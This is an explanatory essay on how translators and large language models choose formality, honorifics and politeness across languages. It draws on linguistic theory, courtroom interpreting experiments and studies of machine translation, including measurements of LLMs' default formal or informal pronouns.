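# How AI translators choose register, politeness and cultural framing

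## Why a translator has to choose

For most of history, only people translated. Since the second half of the twentieth century they have also used software built for translation, such as today's Google Translate, and more recently large language models (LLMs), the general text-producing systems behind products like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. One difficulty for all of them is that languages differ in how much a speaker has to reveal about their relationship with the other person, including who ranks higher, how well they know each other and how much respect is due. An English sentence can leave all of this open, but its Japanese translation usually cannot, so the translator has to supply the missing information. When translating from Japanese into English, the translator has to drop this information or express it another way.

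Linguists call the variety of language that suits a situation, from intimate to ceremonial, its *register*. Register includes formality, but also things like which words belong in a place of worship. The Bible-translation scholar Eugene Nida gives an example in *Principles of Correspondence* (1964) from the Zuñi, a Native American people. Their word *melika*, from English "American", is out of place in a religious ceremony, where speakers use an expression meaning "broad-hats". Both terms refer to the same people, so a translator who checked only for that would have no reason to prefer either.

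### One email in five languages

Take an ordinary business email in English:

> I'm afraid I can't accept this. Could you send me the corrected invoice by Friday?

The writer might be a buyer contacting a supplier she has never met, or someone writing to an old friend who freelances for her. The English suits both. The table translates it for each case into four other languages, with a rough gloss.

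| Language | Reader | Translation | Gloss |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | supplier | Das kann ich leider nicht akzeptieren. Könnten Sie mir bis Freitag die korrigierte Rechnung schicken? | That I unfortunately cannot accept. Could you (respectful) send me the corrected invoice by Friday? |
| German | friend | Das kann ich leider nicht akzeptieren. Könntest du mir bis Freitag die korrigierte Rechnung schicken? | The same, with the familiar "you" |
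| French | supplier | Je regrette, mais je ne peux pas accepter cette facture. Pourriez-vous m'envoyer la facture corrigée d'ici vendredi ? | I regret, but I cannot accept this invoice. Could you (respectful) send me the corrected invoice by Friday? |
| French | friend | Désolée, je ne peux pas accepter ça. Tu pourrais m'envoyer la facture corrigée d'ici vendredi ? | Sorry (woman writing), I can't accept that. Could you (familiar) send me the corrected invoice by Friday? |
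| Japanese | supplier | Mōshiwake gozaimasen ga, kochira wa o-uke itashikanemasu. Kin'yōbi made ni shūsei-go no seikyūsho o o-okuri itadakemasu deshō ka. | There is no excuse, but I (humble) am unable to accept this. Might I (humble) receive the favour of your sending the corrected invoice by Friday? |
| Japanese | friend | Warui kedo, kore wa uketorenai. Kin'yōbi made ni naoshita seikyūsho, okutte kureru? | Bad of me, but can't accept this. Send me the fixed invoice by Friday? |
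| Korean | supplier | Joesonghajiman i cheongguseoneun badadeurigi eoryeopseumnida. Geumyoilkkaji sujeongdoen cheongguseoreul bonae jusigesseumnikka? | I am sorry, but this invoice is difficult to accept (formal). Would you (honorific) send me the corrected invoice by Friday (formal)? |
| Korean | friend | Mianhande igeon badadeuril su eopseo. Geumyoilkkaji gochin cheongguseo bonae jullae? | Sorry, but can't accept this (casual). Will you send me the fixed invoice by Friday (casual)? |

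In German, the first sentence is the same in both versions, and the translator has to choose only at the word for "you" and the verb that agrees with it. A translator into French faces the same choice, but *vous* is also the plural "you", so an email to a whole accounts department takes *vous* however friendly everyone is. Opening with "sorry" adds a smaller choice between *désolé* for a male sender and *désolée* for a female one, though the translator can avoid it by using *malheureusement* ("unfortunately").

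A translator into Japanese or Korean has to make more choices, and make them earlier. The first sentence of the email doesn't mention the reader, but its verb ending must still suit the reader. In the second sentence, a Japanese translator must also choose between a verb that presents the sending as a favour humbly received (*itadaku*) and one that presents it simply as something done for the writer (*kureru*). A Korean translator must decide whether to add the syllable *-si-* to the verb to honour the person who will do the sending, and then choose an ending that sets the tone of the whole sentence.

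Some of the differences in the table come from custom rather than grammar. "I'm afraid" expresses regret without quite apologising, and German *leider* does the same. The Japanese and Korean versions open with an outright apology, a conventional way to begin a polite refusal, so the buyer who received a faulty bill apologises to the firm that made the mistake. A reader in Tokyo or Seoul would probably see the apology as routine, but a lawyer reading an English back-translation years later might not.

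All eight versions translate back into much the same English, so their differences in politeness are lost. Pizziconi's *Re-examining Politeness, Face and the Japanese Language* gives three Japanese versions of "I'll go": *watashi ga mairimasu*, with a humble verb and a polite ending; *watashi ga ikimasu*, with a neutral verb and the same polite ending; and the casual *watashi ga iku*. A translator working into English can try to make up the difference with a "sir", a title or an "if I may", but each of these is more conspicuous than the Japanese verb ending and can make routine courtesy look like servility.

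### The grammar of respect

Linguists call the choice between a familiar and a respectful "you" the T–V distinction, after Latin *tu* and *vos*. *The Pronouns of Power and Solidarity* (Brown and Gilman, 1960) introduced the labels and traced the respectful form back to the fourth century, when Romans began to address their emperor in the plural. The habit spread to other powerful people. Between the twelfth and fourteenth centuries, depending on the language, it settled into what Brown and Gilman call the power semantic, in which the superior says T and receives V. A second rule, the solidarity semantic, developed among equals, who say T to each other if they share enough (a family, a school, a profession) and V if they do not.

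The rules conflict when someone addresses an elder brother, who gets V under the power rule and T under the closeness rule, or a waiter, who gets T for power and V for lack of closeness. Brown and Gilman's main historical claim is that solidarity has come to decide most of these cases. They asked foreign students in Boston in 1957 and 1958 about six such relationships, and only 11 per cent of the French answers, 12 per cent of the German and 27 per cent of the Italian still followed the one-way pattern. The students did not all mean the same thing by closeness, though. Germans said T more readily than the French to a grandfather or an old family servant, and the French said it more readily to a fellow student or a fellow clerk. So even when a French text uses *tu*, a translator into German cannot always use *du*.

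The survey is almost useless as a guide to how people speak in a Berlin office today. It covered 50 Frenchmen, 20 Germans and 11 Italians, all men from upper-middle-class families. Its rules were also tidier than real speech. Blackwell (2007) argues in *Power and solidarity revisited* that Brown and Gilman's focus on the plural as a metaphor cannot explain how routinely children and adults break the expected pattern. Brown and Gilman's vocabulary of power and solidarity has lasted, and so has their observation that a single pronoun has to express both.

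An *honorific* is a word or word form that marks respect for the person addressed or spoken about. A *speech level* is a grammatical degree of politeness that applies to the whole sentence, as in Korean and Japanese verb endings. The two are easy to confuse, but a translator should treat them separately because one can change without the other. In the Korean sentence *Harabeojikkeseo jinjireul deusyeosseoyo* ("Grandfather has eaten"), the subject particle, the noun for "meal" and the verb for "eat" are all honorifics that show respect for the grandfather. The ending *-eoyo* is polite towards the listener. A speaker telling a younger brother the same news would drop the final *-yo* and keep everything else.

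Honorifics depend on more than rank. *The importance of "place" in Japanese politeness* (Haugh, 2005) describes how a secretary at a Japanese company will often use humble forms about her own boss when an outsider telephones. Towards an outsider, she and the boss are on the same side, so she lowers both of them together. Students often drop the polite suffix *-san* from a close friend's name, but put it back when they talk to that friend's parents. A translator therefore needs to know who is listening and which group each person belongs to at that moment, as well as who outranks whom.

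### Face

Why do people bother with any of this? The most influential answer comes from Brown and Levinson (1987), in *Politeness*, a study built on Tamil, the Mayan language Tzeltal, and British and American English. (This is Penelope Brown, no relation to the pronoun study.) They start from *face*, a person's wish to be respected and not imposed upon. It has two sides. Positive face is the wish for approval, and negative face is the wish for freedom from interference. Requests, refusals and complaints threaten one or the other, and politeness is the work speakers do to soften the threat. How much work they do depends on a sum:

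*W = D + P + R*

Here *W* is the weight of the threat, *D* is the social distance between the two people, *P* is the hearer's power over the speaker, and *R* is how much the act counts as an imposition in that culture.

As the weight rises, speakers move along a scale of strategies. Dimitrova-Galaczi, in *Issues in the Definition and Conceptualization of Politeness*, illustrates the scale with requests to wash the dishes, but it also applies to the invoice request. "Send me the corrected invoice by Friday" does nothing to soften the demand. "Shall we get this invoice sorted by Friday?" is positive politeness, which treats the reader as a partner. "Could you send me the corrected invoice?" is negative politeness, which formally leaves the reader free to refuse. "The total here doesn't seem to match our order" is a hint, so the writer could deny having asked for anything. A translator who gets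 every word right can still move the request up or down this scale, because languages differ in which point on it counts as ordinary courtesy.

Brown and Levinson claimed that these principles are universal. Researchers, particularly those working on Japanese and Chinese, have objected that the scheme generalises a Western idea of the individual as someone with a private territory to defend. Yoshiko Matsumoto argued that a Japanese speaker cares more about their position in a group and being accepted by it. Her clearest evidence, which Haugh reproduces, is the sentence "Today is Saturday". It imposes on nobody, yet the speaker must choose between *kyō wa doyōbi da*, *desu* and *de gozaimasu* according to the listener. Sachiko Ide called this kind of politeness *wakimae*, or discernment, which means using the form that the situation calls for, whatever the speaker wants.

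Mayumi Usami, one of the defenders, points out that the formula already includes the hearer's power, so a more powerful listener should draw a more polite ending. Haugh replies that this doesn't answer the objection, because the formula weighs threats and a remark about the day of the week contains none. He seems to be right on that narrow point. Pizziconi makes a better case for the defenders when she argues that Japanese speakers do care about imposing on people, and that cultures differ in what counts as a loss of face and how openly one must attend to it. The objection also risks replacing one stereotype with another. Part of it relies on a picture of the Japanese as collectivists, which psychologists have disputed, and Haugh himself notes that real speakers vary too much for fixed norms to be dictating their honorifics. A translator can leave the theoretical dispute open, because even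 "Today is Saturday", which gives the speaker nothing to be polite about, can't be put into Japanese without settling the relationship between speaker and listener.

### What counts as a good translation

Translation theorists have long disagreed about what a translator owes to the original, and their answers lead to different conclusions about the apology in the Japanese email. The best-known distinction is Nida's, between formal and dynamic equivalence. *Formal equivalence* keeps as close as possible to the original's form and content. It translates nouns as nouns, gives each key term one fixed rendering, and keeps idioms literal, with footnotes to explain them. *Dynamic equivalence* tries to give readers the same relation to the message that the first readers had. Nida's example is Paul's instruction to the Romans to greet one another "with a holy kiss". A formal translation keeps the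 kiss and adds a note about ancient greetings. For a dynamic translation, Nida approved of the English translator J. B. Phillips's version, "give one another a hearty handshake all around".

By this standard the apology in the Japanese email is correct, since a Japanese reader should find the refusal as unremarkable as an English reader finds "I'm afraid". Nida still required a dynamic translation to reflect the meaning and intent of the source, including its sarcasm or irony, rather than paraphrase it freely. He thought formal translation perfectly valid for some readers, such as linguists. He also admitted that his standard has a weakness, because a translator cannot always be sure how the original audience responded.

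Equivalent effect also assumes that a translation has the same purpose as the original, which isn't always true. Munday (2016), in *Functional Theories of Translation*, gives an example from the German theorist Katharina Reiss, in which a politician makes an election speech to win votes and someone translates it for analysts abroad who want to know what the politician promised. The translation doesn't need to persuade the analysts. Hans Vermeer turned this exception into the general rule. In the theory that he and Reiss published in 1984, every translation has a *skopos* (Greek for purpose), and it needs to keep the original's function only if that purpose requires it. A student report from the University of Mainz (2018), summarising Vermeer, notes that one text can have many good translations for different purposes, and that faithful imitation of the source can itself be the purpose. The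 Japanese version of the buyer's email should therefore apologise, but if a court later wants that version in English to see who admitted what, the translator should render the apology and explain that it is a formula.

One worry about skopos theory is that it lets whoever pays for a translation override the author. Christiane Nord, who worked in the same tradition, therefore added a duty of loyalty to the author. The questions of whose purpose should govern a translation and how to state that purpose need separate treatment.

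Juliane House, another German scholar, asked whether readers should notice that a text is a translation. An *overt* translation is openly a translation. Someone who reads one of Churchill's wartime speeches in German knows that Churchill was addressing the British, and reads it as an outsider. A *covert* translation reads like an original, as a business letter or user manual normally should. To achieve this, the translator applies what House calls a cultural filter, adjusting things like directness to the new readers' habits. House wanted these adjustments to be based on research comparing how the two groups actually communicate, because without it the translator is adjusting the text to a stereotype.

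The American translator and theorist Lawrence Venuti distrusts the idea that a translation should pass for an original. In *The Translator's Invisibility* (1995), he attacked *domestication*, which replaces what is foreign in a text with something familiar to the reader. He argued that Anglo-American publishing rewards domestication as fluency, and that readers come away believing the rest of the world thinks as they do. He preferred *foreignization*, which keeps what is foreign visible. The handshake is an easy example for him to criticize. Even the publisher's abstract of Nida's essay describes dynamic equivalence as assimilating the source to the values of the receiving culture. *Farewell, Dynamic Equivalencer* (2011), a post on the literary translator's blog Translationista, recounts a lecture in which Venuti argued from the handshake's flaws that the whole principle was worthless. The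 blogger also dislikes the handshake, which brings to mind Connecticut in the 1960s, but objects that one bad example isn't enough to show that.

The objection is fair, but Venuti is still right that "natural" always means natural to particular readers, usually those with the larger publishing industry. His remedy suits novels better than business correspondence. An English email that asked to "humbly receive the favour of your sending" would be faithful to the Japanese verb, but it would also misrepresent the culture by making an ordinary accountant sound like a courtier.

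### Why no version is neutral

Brown and Gilman collected cases of people fighting over these forms, which give some indication of what the forms express. During the French Revolution, the Committee of Public Safety condemned the respectful *vous* as a relic of feudalism and ordered everyone to say *tu*. The early Quakers said "thou" to rich and poor alike, and one convert, Thomas Ellwood, recorded that his father beat him with his fists for using it with him. In French Africa, Europeans said *tu* to Africans and required *vous* in return, a custom that the French minister in Algeria urged his countrymen to give up in 1957. A translator putting into French an English novel set in Algiers in 1955 must decide whether a European policeman says *tu* or *vous* to an Algerian witness. The English author may not have indicated whether the policeman shows the colonial contempt that *tu* would convey,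 but the translator has to choose one form or the other.

English speakers can put off such decisions. Brown and Gilman describe a new PhD who isn't yet comfortable calling his old professor by first name and for a while uses only what they call the "uncommitted" *you*. A French speaker can't do this, because the verb form shows his choice even if he avoids the pronoun. So whoever translates the invoice email into French or German commits the writer to a claim she never made. *Du* to a stranger presumes a friendship, and *Sie* to a colleague of ten years suggests that something has gone wrong between them. Very humble Japanese places the buyer below her own supplier. Translation into English makes claims too, since a Korean office where everyone says "you" and "can't" seems to have no ranks. When Phillips replaces the early Christians' kiss with a handshake, he makes a claim about whose customs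 are normal, and his readers never learn about the kiss.

### How an LLM translates

Developers train a dedicated translation system on many sentences paired with human translations, until it can estimate which target sentence is most probable given the source. Many such systems translated one sentence at a time, so they missed any evidence for *du* or *Sie* in earlier sentences. For *When Does Translation Require Context?* (2021), researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere trained small models to translate TED talks from English into 14 languages. They measured how much more probable each word of the correct translation became when a model was also given the preceding sentences. Respectful pronouns and honorifics were among the words that gained the most. Korean and especially Japanese had more of these context-dependent formality words than the languages with a T–V distinction.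 Yet the common context-aware systems that the researchers tested did only marginally better overall than systems without context.

An LLM learns to translate as a by-product of broader training. Its developers train it to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge amount of text in many languages, most of it not translated from anything, and then to follow instructions. When someone asks for a German version of the invoice email, the model writes it token by token, and each token depends on everything before it: the request, the English text, any remark about who is writing to whom, and the German so far. The model has to choose a level of formality at the start of the second sentence, because *Könnten* goes with *Sie* and *Könntest* with *du*. *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (Merx, Vylomova and Cohn, 2026) uses two functions to show how LLMs differ from traditional systems.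 A traditional system computes *t = f(s)*, a translation from the source alone, while an LLM can compute *t = f(s, c)*, where *c* is a plain-language note on audience and purpose, which translators call a brief. In one of the paper's examples, a 27-billion-parameter model translated "I am glad that you agree" into French with a stiff *vous*, but switched to *tu* when instructed to write a sarcastic message between two friends. Developers can also build a formal/informal switch into a dedicated system, but someone then has to know which setting is right. If the request says nothing about the reader, the LLM still has to write *Könnten* or *Könntest*, and it defaults to the form that its training made most probable.

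## How register and politeness change what listeners believe

A wrong *du* in an email can embarrass the person who signed it. It is harder to establish whether the mistake also makes readers less likely to believe her or do what she asks. Most of the evidence comes from courtrooms, where a witness answers in one language, an interpreter repeats the answer in another, and jurors who often understand only the second have to decide whether to believe the witness.

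The research began with witnesses who didn't need an interpreter. In the 1970s, William O'Barr and his colleagues at Duke University noticed that some witnesses, mostly women or men of low social status, used many more hedges ("kinda", "I guess"), hesitations and polite forms than others. They called this style "powerless". *How the Speech Style of Court Interpreters Impacts Citizen Judges' Perceptions* (Tang, 2023) describes how O'Barr's team then recorded the same testimony with and without these features and played the recordings to mock jurors. Most of the jurors thought the witness less competent, less intelligent and less trustworthy in the powerless version.

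### Berk-Seligson's mock jurors

If a few hedges can change what listeners believe about a witness, an interpreter can cause that change by accident. For *The Bilingual Courtroom*, Berk-Seligson studied 114 hours of recordings from American courts and found that Spanish–English interpreters worried about vocabulary but mostly didn't notice when they changed a speaker's tone. When a lawyer asked one defendant what kind of house it was, he answered *Es una casa chica* ("It's a small house"). The interpreter told the court, "Well, it's a small house."

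She tested the effect of such changes with the matched-guise technique, in which listeners rate a speaker after hearing one of several versions of the same content. Mock jurors heard Spanish testimony with an English interpretation that either kept or dropped a given feature. They rated how convincing, competent, intelligent and trustworthy the witness seemed.

Jurors rated witnesses higher on all four qualities when the interpreter kept their polite forms of address. In *The impact of politeness in witness testimony*, Berk-Seligson (2002) concluded that an interpreter can alter a jury's impression of a witness in this way. Very formal English also raised all four ratings, but hedges lowered jurors' opinion of the witness. Jurors also generally found witnesses less intelligent or trustworthy when the interpreter used the passive voice, according to a summary in The Open University's *Exploring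 languages and cultures*. In *Themes and methodological issues in Court Interpreting research*, Hale reviews the hedging and politeness experiments and reports which differences were significant, but not how large they were.

These results only partly match O'Barr's. His powerless style included polite forms, and his listeners gave lower ratings to witnesses whose grammar was too bookish, whereas Berk-Seligson's jurors rewarded both politeness and formality. A speculative explanation is that an ordinary witness who uses stiff, elaborate English seems to be trying too hard, while an interpreter who uses it sounds professional, which reflects well on the witness. The results do suggest that "more polite" is too crude a description of what a translator changes. A translator can make an English refusal more courteous by adding "sir", or by writing "I think it might perhaps be a little difficult".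 If the courtroom results apply elsewhere, adding "sir" improves listeners' opinion of the speaker, but hedging this heavily lowers it.

Deciding which version was faithful is also a problem. Hale points out that Spanish speakers use *señor* and *señora* far more often than English speakers use "sir" and "ma'am", frequently just to get someone's attention. An interpreter who keeps every one therefore makes the witness sound more deferential than he was, but dropping them all may make him sound curt.

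The mock jurors who understood Spanish answered differently. Hedges in the English had no significant effect on their ratings. Politeness made the witness seem more competent and intelligent to them, but not more convincing or trustworthy. Berk-Seligson suggested that Spanish-speaking cultures are more tolerant of hedging. Hale thinks it more likely that these jurors listened to the witness, and that their ratings of competence and intelligence were really ratings of the interpreter, whose omissions they could hear. Her explanation seems better, because Spanish speakers in her own experiment, who judged Spanish testimony directly, did not show the tolerance Berk-Seligson proposed. If she is right, an interpreter's style has most influence on what people believe when they cannot follow the original.

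### How interpreters change a witness's style

Sandra Hale's *The treatment of register variation in court interpreting* (1997) analysed eleven hours of Spanish–English testimony from four Australian cases. The interpreters tended to raise the level of formality when they spoke English and lower it when they spoke Spanish. This made witnesses sound more educated to the court and lawyers sound plainer to the witnesses. A study of sign-language interpreters in Scottish courts found much the same pattern. The interpreters replaced "assume" with "think" and "incident" with "trouble" because they believed deaf witnesses would not understand the harder words, although British Sign Language has equivalents for them.

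Hale's larger 2004 study, which covered 17 cases and 1,379 answers, had more mixed results. The interpreters produced more hesitations and grammatical errors than the witnesses, but fewer hedges, repetitions and fillers. Some interpreters consistently added features of powerless speech, some consistently removed them, and some did both. None systematically tried to copy the witness's style.

She then had mock jurors rate testimony from four witnesses. Spanish speakers heard the original. English speakers heard the interpretation given in court, a polished version with all the powerless features removed, or a version that reproduced the witness's own hesitations and hedges as closely as possible. The polished version scored highest on credibility, competence and intelligence. Three of the court interpreters improved their witness's standing compared with the Spanish original, and the fourth,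 who added hesitations and mistakes, damaged it. The version that copied the witness's style scored almost exactly the same as the Spanish original.

This last result is the best evidence that a translation can leave a speaker's credibility as it was. But the two groups had different first languages, so they may have meant different things by the same score. In a review of *The Discourse of Court Interpreting*, the book in which Hale published the study, Angermeyer (2005) criticizes her for making quantitative claims without tests of statistical significance. He also rejects her claim that the results apply to any pair of languages, since only some languages have a T–V distinction.

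Angermeyer's more interesting objection is to Hale's conclusion that interpreters should reproduce a witness's style as an actor would. Taiwan's official manual for court interpreters imposes the same duty. Angermeyer argues that jurors who distrust hesitant speakers are applying a prejudice about class and education, and that interpreters shouldn't act out a witness's hesitation for them. He is right that hedging is poor evidence of dishonesty. But interpreters who tidy up a witness's speech give that witness an advantage over a hesitant one who speaks English, and they may also remove a "perhaps" that the witness meant.

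### Why listeners don't notice

Listeners usually can't separate the interpreter's style from the speaker's. In Tang's experiment, sixty people in Taiwan listened to a mock trial in which a Vietnamese defendant admitted killing someone while driving drunk. The defendant spoke in a powerless style, and his voice was the same in both recordings. Only the interpreter's Mandarin differed, with 16 hedges and 14 hesitations in one version and none in the other. Participants who heard the hedged version rated the defendant less trustworthy and less convincing, and on average they recommended a longer sentence.

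The groups had only 30 people each, and Tang recruited them through friends and family, so the difference in sentences is suggestive at best. In interviews afterwards, most people in both groups were satisfied with the interpreter. Those who heard the smooth version said its neutral tone suited a courtroom, and those who heard the hesitant version said it conveyed the defendant's emotions faithfully. Few of them could understand the Vietnamese, so each group took the style it heard as a sign of good interpreting.

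Two Japanese experiments by Mizuno, which Tang summarises, found a similar effect from word choice. In one, mock lay judges were more inclined to think the defendant guilty when the interpreter chose words with incriminating overtones. In the other, they were more likely to believe that he had expressed remorse when the interpreter culturally adapted the defendant's words to bring it out. A translator makes this kind of choice when adding a conventional apology to a Japanese email or removing one from an English version. *Impacts of Interpreters on Mock Judges* (Nakamura, 2008) also found that interpreters' interventions in a mock trial full of slang seriously affected the lay judges' impressions.

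People rarely catch these changes later either. American courts keep their record of interpreted testimony in English alone, so a defendant who appeals because of poor interpreting usually can't produce the original words. Sometimes the speaker notices at once, but most people who need a translator aren't in a position to. Hale repeats a case in which a father told his daughter, in Italian, to tell a man he was an idiot. She told the man, "My father won't accept your offer," and her father scolded her for it.

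### From impressions to decisions

A juror can think less of a witness without changing the verdict. Hosch, Mendoza and colleagues (2000), in *Well…ah…*, measured verdicts, using Hispanic mock jurors and a prosecution witness. When the witness testified through an interpreter without hedges and hesitations, 47 per cent of jurors convicted the defendant, compared with 34 per cent when the testimony included them. The effect depended on which language was the juror's stronger one, so the 13-point gap is not a general estimate.

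A much larger study, *The effect of interpreting modes on witness credibility assessments* (Hale, Martschuk and colleagues, 2017), suggests otherwise. It used a simulated trial with 447 mock jurors in Australia. Some heard the accused speak English, some heard him through an interpreter who took turns with him, and some through an interpreter who spoke at the same time. Jurors viewed his evidence significantly more favourably when the interpreter took turns with him, but this made no difference to the verdict. The study varied the method of interpreting rather than politeness or register, so it doesn't refute Hosch and colleagues. It does show that a better impression of a speaker need not change the decision, particularly when jurors have other evidence.

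### Emails through machine translation

The closest written equivalent to the courtroom work is an experiment in *Understanding Cross-lingual Pragmatic Misunderstandings in Email Communication* (Lim, Cosley and Fussell, 2022). Students wrote emails making requests, such as for a week off work or the cancellation of a fine. The set contained 30 emails by native English speakers, 30 written in English by Chinese speakers, and 30 written in Chinese by Chinese speakers and translated into English by Microsoft's Bing translator. The writers rated how polite they had meant to sound. Then 225 Americans who spoke only English each read six emails, rated how polite the sender sounded, and said whether they would grant the request. All the ratings used seven-point scales.

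| Average | Native English | Chinese speakers' English | Machine-translated Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar errors per email | 1.8 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| Clarity | 5.93 | 5.69 | 4.48 |
| Politeness heard minus politeness intended | −0.11 | +0.08 | −0.59 |
| Liking for the sender | 4.86 | 4.60 | 4.10 |
| Likelihood of accepting the request | 5.43 | 5.29 | 4.66 |

The translated emails had the fewest grammar errors but did worst on every other measure. Their senders had meant to be about as polite as the other senders, but readers found them less polite, liked them less and were less willing to help. The Chinese speakers did better writing in their own imperfect English, but they were students with high English test scores, and people with weaker English might not.

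The difference can't all be attributed to tone, because readers also found the translations much less clear. Clarity correlated more strongly with accepting the request (0.58) than misread politeness did (−0.31), and the experiment cannot separate the two causes. Among these studies of written machine translation, its measure of willingness to reply and accept comes closest to testing whether tone persuades. None of the studies tested whether changing the politeness or register of a translation changes a reader's mind about an argument.

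Lim and colleagues also varied what readers knew. One group saw only an English name, a second saw a Chinese name and a note that the sender was not a native speaker, and a third was also told that a machine had translated the email. Readers who saw only the English name underestimated the politeness of the translated emails by 1.05 points, compared with 0.26 points for those who knew about the sender's background. Mentioning the machine translation as well made no significant further difference. Readers apparently blamed the sender less for an odd tone when they had another explanation for it.

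Other experiments on labels have had mixed results on whether it helps to disclose machine translation. In a study by Gao and colleagues, which Lim and colleagues summarise, people who believed they were chatting through machine translation blamed their partner less for misunderstandings and thought better of them. In another, by Hale and Eleta (a different Hale), about 70 per cent of American participants didn't read tour reviews that they knew were machine-translated. Asscher and Glikson, in *Human evaluations of machine translation in an ethically charged situation*, gave 284 people the same translation, credited to either a machine or a human, and found a bias against the machine.

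A note about AI can count against a writer even when no translation is involved. In *Effects of Using Artificial Intelligence on Interpersonal Perceptions of Job Applicants*, Weiss, Liu and colleagues showed 244 people a job application, with or without a note saying that the candidate had used AI to write or revise it. The note lowered ratings of the candidate's warmth and competence and made participants less willing to hire them. In a second experiment, willingness to hire fell from 3.38 out of 5 with no help to 2.85 with AI and 2.92 with help from a friend. Much of the penalty therefore seems to be for having had help at all. These results may conflict with those of Lim and colleagues because Lim's translated emails had faults that the sender's background could excuse, whereas a note about AI on an email that already reads well can only take credit away from its writer.

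### From interpreters to LLMs

The courtroom findings may not all apply to LLM translation, because pauses and "um" belong mostly to speech, and several of the experiments bundled them with hedges. But Berk-Seligson separately tested forms of address, formality, hedges and the passive voice, and an LLM has to make choices about all of these in writing too. A 2011 study by Lee, which Tang describes, compared interpreters with translators working on real testimony. The translators, who didn't face the time pressure of a courtroom, preserved the witnesses' style better but still departed from it, and their attempts to copy broken speech sometimes made it sound more broken than the original.

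In one respect the effect may be stronger in writing. A juror can see and hear the witness, and can see that someone else is interpreting. A supplier who receives the buyer's invoice email in German has only the text, under the buyer's name, and may not know that a model chose the words. This fits the results from Lim and colleagues, whose uninformed readers greatly misread politeness. When an LLM translation is fluent, the supplier has even less reason to suspect that a cold sentence doesn't reflect the buyer's own tone.

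More fluent translation should also remove some of the harm. Bing's output in 2022 was often unclear, and a modern LLM would probably fix much of that, which would reduce the difference in how readers respond to requests. The existing numbers are not enough to work out how much of the difference would remain because of tone alone. These experiments also don't test the choice between *tu* and *vous*, or between Japanese verb endings. Most of the courtroom research concerns Spanish translated into English, and an optional English "sir" is a poor guide to a verb ending that a Japanese speaker cannot omit.

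LLMs also differ from human interpreters in scale. Hale's interpreters changed testimony in different ways, so a witness who lost credibility through one might have gained it through another. If an LLM softens complaints or makes requests more formal by default, it will tend to do so for everyone who gives it the same kind of text without instructions. Even a small effect on each reader would then consistently favour some writers and disadvantage others, and most of those writers couldn't read the translation well enough to notice.

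## Forms of address, honorifics and directness

A model choosing between *Sie* and *du* in the buyer's invoice email can use the sentence itself and any other text she has supplied. If neither helps, it can rely on how often each form followed similar words in its training data.

### What a model has to go on

Some English sentences are enough on their own to show whether a German translation should use the formal *Sie* or the informal *du*. "Could you send me the corrected invoice, sir?" calls for *Sie*, and "Send us the invoice, mate" for *du*. Titles, surnames and slang are cues because each appeared more often with one form than the other in the training text. A source language with its own T–V distinction gives a stronger but imperfect cue, since a French *vous* may only mean that the email has several readers.

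Other cues, such as first names, are misleading. Many Americans call their bosses by their first names, so a reader can infer almost nothing about rank from "Dear Karen", but a Japanese employee who wrote to a supervisor this way would be implying an oddly close relationship. In *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity*, Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel (2025) gave GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, five emails from American employees to their supervisors. When they asked only for a Japanese translation, the model added the respectful suffix *-san* or *-sama* but still addressed the supervisors by first name, as an American would.

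Many sentences contain no useful cue, so the model needs the surrounding text, such as a greeting, a signature or an earlier message. How much this helps seems to depend on what the model has to infer. Merx and colleagues tested Google's open-weight model Gemma-3-27B on sentences where the only clue to a person's gender was in the sentence before. The model chose the right gender 47.0 per cent of the time without that earlier sentence and 67.5 per cent with it. For tone, however, a whole paragraph of context made almost no difference. The researchers measured tone with *adaptedness*, a score from 0 to 100 for how well a translation fits its audience and purpose. Adding the paragraph changed the average score by −2.3 or +0.3 points, depending on the layout of the request.

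A likely reason is that a "she" in the previous sentence points directly to a particular word ending, whereas friends rarely mention in conversation that they are friends. The model has to infer the relationship and apply it to every sentence. Merx and colleagues also read the reasoning that a newer model, Gemma-4-31B, wrote before answering. It tended to draft a translation immediately and then revisit individual word choices, without considering the audience.

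Describing the situation to an LLM improves its translations slightly. *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (Haznitrama and Oh, 2026) tested ten systems on film and television dialogue translated between Arabic, Bengali, Indonesian and Korean. An LLM judge checked each line against yes/no criteria on meaning, tone and social fit. On a set of difficult scenes, the seven LLMs in the study met 36.4 per cent of the criteria when they received only the line, and 40.3 per cent when they also received the setting and the speakers' relationship. More detailed briefs, which are a way of stating the speaker's intent, helped more.

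If nothing in the text shows which form to use, the model still gives each one a probability. Suppose it puts *Könnten* at 60 per cent and *Könntest* at 40. A system that samples from these probabilities will write *du* in about two attempts out of five, while one that always takes the most probable token, as Gemma did in these tests, will write *Sie* every time. A slight imbalance in the training text can therefore become a fixed rule in the output, and a user who reruns the sentence to check it will get the same answer.

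### How formal is the default?

Researchers can measure this lean with CoCoA-MT, a dataset that Maria Nadejde and colleagues released in 2022. It contains English sentences from general chat, telephone conversations and call centres, each with a formal and an informal human translation. Annotators marked the words that make each translation formal or informal, such as *Sie* and *du* and the verbs that agree with them. A program can search for these words to classify a model's output as formal or informal, without needing another model to judge it.

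The dataset mainly tests whether a system can follow an instruction to be formal or informal. Merx and colleagues also ran Gemma-3-27B on it without asking for either. The table gives the percentage of formal translations among those that contained at least one of the marked words.

| Target language | General chat | Telephone | Call centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 10.6 | 9.9 | 78.0 |
| Spanish | 2.7 | 6.2 | 56.3 |
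| French | 65.8 | 59.7 | 95.3 |
| Hindi | 68.2 | 51.8 | 95.0 |
| Italian | 1.4 | 3.9 | 29.4 |
| Japanese | 36.8 | 26.7 | 69.9 |
| Dutch | 0.0 | 4.3 | 29.4 |

These figures only partly support the common claim that LLMs default to formal language. Merx and colleagues lean towards that claim when they suggest that models fall back on the written style that dominates their training text. It holds for French but not for Dutch, and in German it depends on the topic. Someone who tried the model only on casual Italian would conclude that it is far too familiar. The request didn't mention a register, so the wording of the call-centre sentences was presumably enough to raise German from 10.6 per cent formal to 78.0.

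These percentages are shares of sentences, so they don't mean that a German customer has a 78 per cent chance of *Sie* each time. They also exclude translations with no marked word. In a related run on the same dataset, only 39 per cent of the Japanese translations contained a marked word, compared with 81 per cent of the Dutch, so the Japanese row may describe a minority of the model's Japanese translations.

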